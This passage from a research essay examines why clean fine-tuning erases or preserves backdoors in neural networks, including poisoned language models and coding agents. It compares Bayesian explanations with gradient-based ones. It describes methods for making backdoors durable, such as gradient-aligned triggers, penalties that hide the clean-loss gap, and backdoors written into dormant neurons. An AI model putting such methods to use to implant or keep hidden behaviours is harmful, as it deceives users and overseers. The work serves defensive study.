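Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order for each task. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task dropped once training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's, replicated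 the reduction in forgetting but found that the method made new learning slightly worse.

If forgetting explains erasure, methods that reduce forgetting should preserve backdoors, but the evidence is mixed. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) concludes that an attacker can use a backdoor to make one such method, elastic weight consolidation, retain misinformation from task to task. However, Cui and colleagues found that ordinary triggers faded even when the later training included clean examples from the original task.

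One possible reason is that these methods protect only what matters for the data they are given. In elastic weight consolidation, for example, the penalty depends on the examples used to measure the Fisher information. In the three-weight network, the trigger initially adds 6 to the output. Plain fine-tuning in infinitely small steps on a clean example with label 1 reduces this to 5.45. With a penalty just strong enough to choose among the weights that fit this label, the effect falls to 4.24 if the Fisher information comes from clean examples alone, but only to 5.82 if half the examples contain the trigger. A user who has only clean data may therefore fail to protect a backdoor, or even weaken it.

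Data replay has the same limitation. Cui and colleagues replayed clean sentences, which preserve a trigger whose gradients are aligned with the clean task but contain no information about the poisoned examples.

Other results fit the lost-memory explanation better. The order of the data mattered in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it would not matter to a Bayesian learner. D3 rewards distance from the old weights in the last layer, which is almost the reverse of elastic weight consolidation. It erased a Blended backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning left almost intact.

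*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner as forgetting if training on labels drawn from its own predictions changes those predictions on average. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives hypothesis B a weight of 0.6 and hypothesis C a weight of 0.4. On a stamped cat, B gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 and C gives it 0.01. The learner draws "aeroplane" with probability 0.598, which raises B's weight to 0.993. Otherwise it draws "cat", which lowers B's weight to 0.015. B's average weight is still 0.6, so the learner's predictions don't change on average. The paper proves that exact Bayesian conditioning never causes forgetting in this sense, even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Gradient descent does, even on data from a single unchanging source.

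Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, appear to contradict this by showing that exact inference can forget, but they use "forget" to mean losing accuracy on an old task. In their example, a model that can represent only one average sees numbers around −1, then the same quantity of numbers around +1, and ends near zero. The new numbers conflict with the old ones, whereas clean photographs do not conflict with the poisoned training data.

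Kessler and colleagues also tried to carry a near-exact posterior from task to task in a network with ten hidden neurons. They sampled each posterior with an accurate but slow method, fitted a smooth density to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot, although it could learn all five tasks at once. They blame the fitted density, which left out regions of weights needed for the next task. If a detailed summary of the posterior loses so much in a tiny network, a single set of weights could easily lose the evidence for a backdoor.

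### Inference from less data

Erasure might instead be the correct inference from the clean data alone. A defender has no reason to trust the attacker's photographs, and a learner that had never seen them would have little evidence that a checkerboard means "aeroplane". *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) describes a learner of this kind, designed to estimate the posterior given only the last N datasets and forget older ones.

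Christiano and colleagues prove a result that supports the normal answer. Their measure of a class of functions is its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. After m − 1 random examples, a suitable learner predicts the label of another random input with an error rate of at most d/m. Now suppose the examples come from a backdoored function that differs from the original on a share ε of inputs. If the trigger is itself a random input, the chance that the learner fails to predict the original function's answer to it is at most about

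d/m + (m − 1)ε

The second term covers the chance that an example exposes the learner to the backdoor. With d = 10, ε = 0.000001 and m = 3,000, the total is about 0.6%.

The theorem gives little assurance about real image classifiers, though. Large networks can fit all of CIFAR-10 with random labels, which suggests a VC dimension in the tens of thousands. With 2,500 photographs, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. An attacker also chooses the checkerboard deliberately rather than drawing it at random from ordinary photographs.

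A prior that favours simple functions could make backdoors less probable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian AI system designed to explain data rather than pursue goals, and expect its prior to favour honest theories without hidden agendas. A backdoor is a kind of hidden agenda, so a similar prior would count against it.

However, fine-tuned networks do not behave as if they had been trained only on the clean data. In one of Li and colleagues' BadNets tests, a network trained from scratch on 5% of the training set classified 61% of images correctly, while a network fine-tuned on the same clean data stayed near 82%. The fine-tuned network must have kept much of what it had learned about ordinary photographs from the attacker's data. Repaired networks can also relearn their old backdoor from a few poisoned images, too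 few to implant one in a network that never had a backdoor.

### Gradient descent as posterior sampling

Erasure counts as inference from the clean data only if fine-tuning leads to weights that are typical of the clean-data posterior. Several papers argue that gradient descent does something similar.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyse training at a constant learning rate. Each step uses a random batch, so the weights never settle exactly at the minimum but keep moving around it. For a single weight, the variance of this movement is

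εC / (2SA)

where ε is the learning rate, S is the batch size, C is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and A is the curvature of the loss. With N examples and a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/(NA). The two are equal when ε = 2S/(NC), so at the right learning rate the moving weight acts as a sample from the posterior.

The Bayesian analysis assumes that the weights stay near one minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. The second assumption fails for a weight that only the trigger activates, because changing that weight doesn't affect the loss on clean data. The clean-data posterior for that weight is therefore as wide as the prior, and a typical sample from it would no longer contain the attacker's value. But gradient descent leaves the weight almost exactly where the attacker set it, because the gradient and its noise are both zero in that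 direction.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compare the functions that networks learn instead of their individual weights. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one when it had no training errors, and counted how often each pattern of test labels appeared. Then they estimated how probable each pattern would be among randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely, and both strongly favoured simple functions that generalise well.

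These experiments suggest that training from scratch on clean data would seldom produce a backdoor, but the networks all learned two-class tasks, and the result averages over many random starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from a single set of weights, which the attacker has chosen.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review two conflicting tests of whether randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise as well as networks trained by gradient descent. With at most 32 training examples, the random networks generalised worse. With much more data, most weight settings that fit the data generalised about as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues studied the gap between these tests using networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They found that gradient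 descent's advantage generally shrank as the data grew. Training may therefore resemble posterior sampling more closely when data are plentiful.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that real training probably does not sample from the posterior, partly because the noise in gradient descent is stronger in steep directions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that training would sample from the posterior if the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker claim, that training reaches separate low-loss regions in proportion to how much of the prior they contain.

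They also found that "poisoned" CIFAR-10 networks occupy a smaller region of weight space than ordinary ones, so a random draw is less likely to produce them. These networks had no trigger and were only trained to perform badly on a held-out set of images. If backdoored networks are similarly rare, a generic prior would assign them less probability than ordinary networks.

A network can be rare under the prior and still change little during fine-tuning. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), noiseless gradient training and the Bayesian posterior can give different results when training gets stuck in a local minimum. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) describes late training as sampling from a modified posterior limited to the weights that training can reach. A short run of clean fine-tuning from a backdoored network may never get near the regions that hold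 most of the posterior probability.

### Slightly unequal fit

A backdoored network may be slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs, in which case clean data are evidence against the backdoor. Li and colleagues' stamped photographs provided about 20,700 nats of evidence for the backdoor, so to outweigh this, 2,500 clean photographs would each have to provide 8.3 nats against it. If a clean network gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the backdoored one would have to give it about 0.0002. Such a network would misclassify nearly every ordinary photograph, whereas real backdoored networks are about as accurate as clean ones.

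Unequal fit can therefore explain erasure only if the network has already lost most of the old evidence. A gap of 0.001 nats per photograph would then be enough to matter, but hard to measure. If the difference in log-probability between two networks had a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats across photographs, the standard error of the mean difference on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs would be 0.001 nats, as large as the gap.

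Studies of erasure usually report clean accuracy instead of this gap. Wei et al. and Pham et al. came closer to measuring it. They tracked the clean loss along the line in weight space from a backdoored network to its fine-tuned version and found that it hardly changed. But the Bayesian calculation requires a comparison with a network trained the same way but without the backdoor.

An attacker can also try to shrink the gap in clean loss. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) says the attacker should limit this change and notes that the elastic weight consolidation penalty approximates it. With Fisher information from clean data and λ = 1, the penalty estimates the gap in nats per example.

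If the gap drives erasure, new clean examples should weaken a backdoor and repeated ones should not. Shen and colleagues found roughly this pattern with reviews, as did Zhan and colleagues with records of coding agents. Gradients explain these results equally well, because examples that a network already fits produce only small gradients.

Min and colleagues found that heavily poisoned networks are easier to clean. Unequal fit could explain this if heavy poisoning also worsened the fit to clean data enough. But Xu and colleagues found that their networks with a poorer fit were harder to repair, which is evidence against that explanation as a general rule.

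### Clean data that resemble the trigger

Clean data could contain accidental counterexamples to the backdoor. Li and colleagues conjectured that black borders from data augmentation act this way. Unlike unequal fit, these counterexamples could provide enough evidence in their experiment. Ten epochs on 2,500 photographs produce 25,000 random crops, and about 10,000 of them have a completely black corner where the checkerboard would be. About 9,000 of those show something other than an aeroplane. If the network responded to a black corner exactly as it does to the trigger, these crops would provide about 41,000 nats of evidence against the backdoor, twice the evidence for it. The real figure is lower because a black corner differs from the checkerboard trigger.

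Under this explanation, erasure should depend on the trigger's position and appearance. Li and colleagues' results only partly fit this. The position of the checkerboard trigger mattered, but Cutout's small squares removed most of the Blended backdoor even though they don't look like the Blended trigger.

Accidental counterexamples may also explain why ordinary text quickly removed the false alarms in Souly and colleagues' language models but left most of the backdoor in place. A Bayesian learner and a network trained by gradient descent could both behave this way.

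### Hypotheses that share weights

In a Bayesian mixture, each hypothesis makes fixed predictions and has its own probability. A network has one set of weights that must produce both the normal answers and the backdoor behavior, so training cannot reduce confidence in the backdoor while keeping it stored unchanged elsewhere.

Sharing parameters does not in itself violate Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to whole sets of weights, so learning about one weight may change what she expects of another. But she keeps every set that still fits the data, in proportion to its probability. Training instead moves a network from one set to the next, by a route that depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and the starting point.

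If shared weights explain erasure, it should depend on how clean and backdoor gradients align. Evidence from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents partly supports this. Their backdoors weakened when the alignment was negative, but also in altered models where it was slightly positive.

The table compares the five explanations. "Inferred" means that the argument combines published results but does not come from any one of them.

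| Explanation | Where the argument comes from | Does it predict an effect of the learning rate? | Result that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | Published for forgetting in general by Kirkpatrick and colleagues and Sanati and colleagues; inferred for backdoors | Yes | One poisoned image can restore a repaired backdoor |
| Less evidence | Published in part by Christiano and colleagues; inferred for fine-tuning | No | Networks keep what the attacker's data taught them about ordinary images |
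| Unequal fit | Inferred | No | Backdoored networks are nearly as accurate as clean ones |
| Trigger-like data | Conjectured by Li and colleagues for augmented images | No | Cutout removes most of the Blended backdoor |
| Shared weights | Published as gradient alignment by Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Some backdoors fade despite positive alignment |

The learning rate is the most useful test because Sha and colleagues varied it while keeping the data the same, and the Blended backdoor survived only at the low rate. Of the five, only lost memory and shared weights predict such a difference. They are compatible, since the old evidence exists only in the weights, and clean training changes those weights because the normal task uses them too. The other three may still affect which backdoors disappear first.

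### Why survival does not confirm conditioning

Some backdoors survive clean training almost unchanged, as Bayes' rule predicts, but their survival doesn't by itself show that training follows the rule. A weight that receives no gradient keeps its value, apart from any weight decay, whether or not any evidence ever supported that value.

One could distinguish the two explanations with a simple experiment, by writing a backdoor into dormant neurons by hand, without any training examples, and then fine-tuning the network on clean data. A Bayesian with a generic prior would have no reason to believe in this backdoor, but it would probably survive the fine-tuning because the clean loss does not depend on those neurons' weights.

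The two explanations predict different results in some existing experiments. In Cui and colleagues' models, clean sentences contradicted neither the ordinary trigger nor the gradient-aligned one, so a Bayesian learner should have kept both, but only the gradient-aligned trigger kept its full strength.

Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far clean training can raise the backdoor loss:

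L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔ cos φ

Here Δ is the maximum size of the change in the weights, cos φ is the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients, and β, υ and G are positive constants. They conclude that with perfect alignment, clean training would not raise the backdoor loss. The inequality guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β, so a larger change could damage even a perfectly aligned backdoor. The limit does not depend on how much evidence the attacker's data provided.

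### The best Bayesian reply

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply that training only approximates conditioning, and that the learning rate determines which data the network conditions on. With small steps, the network stays near the attacker's weights, which still reflect the attacker's training data. With large steps, it moves more widely and comes closer to a sample from the clean-data posterior, where backdoors are rare. This argument is an inference from the results of Mandt and colleagues and of Mingard and colleagues. It explains both of Sha and colleagues' outcomes and why large steps can erase a backdoor that no example contradicts.

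If the reply is right, cutting the batch size should help as much as raising the learning rate by the same factor, because the spread of the weights in Mandt and colleagues' formula is proportional to ε/S, the learning rate divided by the batch size. But in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 weakened their durable backdoor much more than cutting the batch size to a quarter did. This is not a decisive test, because the formula describes plain gradient descent and people usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, which responds differently to batch size.

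If fine-tuning discounted all old evidence equally, that would explain erasure, but the discount would have to be so large that the network would probably lose more accuracy than fine-tuned networks do. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 is enough to plant a BadNets backdoor, so the prior against the backdoor can hardly exceed the 2,070 nats of evidence that those images provide. To reduce the 20,700 nats of evidence for the backdoor to that level, the network would have to discount old evidence at least tenfold. The attacker's 45,000 correctly labelled photographs would then count as at most 4,500. Training from scratch on the 2,500 clean photographs alone gave 61% accuracy, and adding the equivalent of 4,500 more would probably not raise it to the level that fine-tuned networks keep.

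The results would fit better with a more selective discount that preserves evidence about ordinary photographs while evidence about the trigger fades. Clean training does something like this because it keeps reinforcing the normal task. But accepting either version of the discount means giving up the original prediction that the backdoor keeps its full weight until an example contradicts it, because that prediction depended on the old evidence counting in full.
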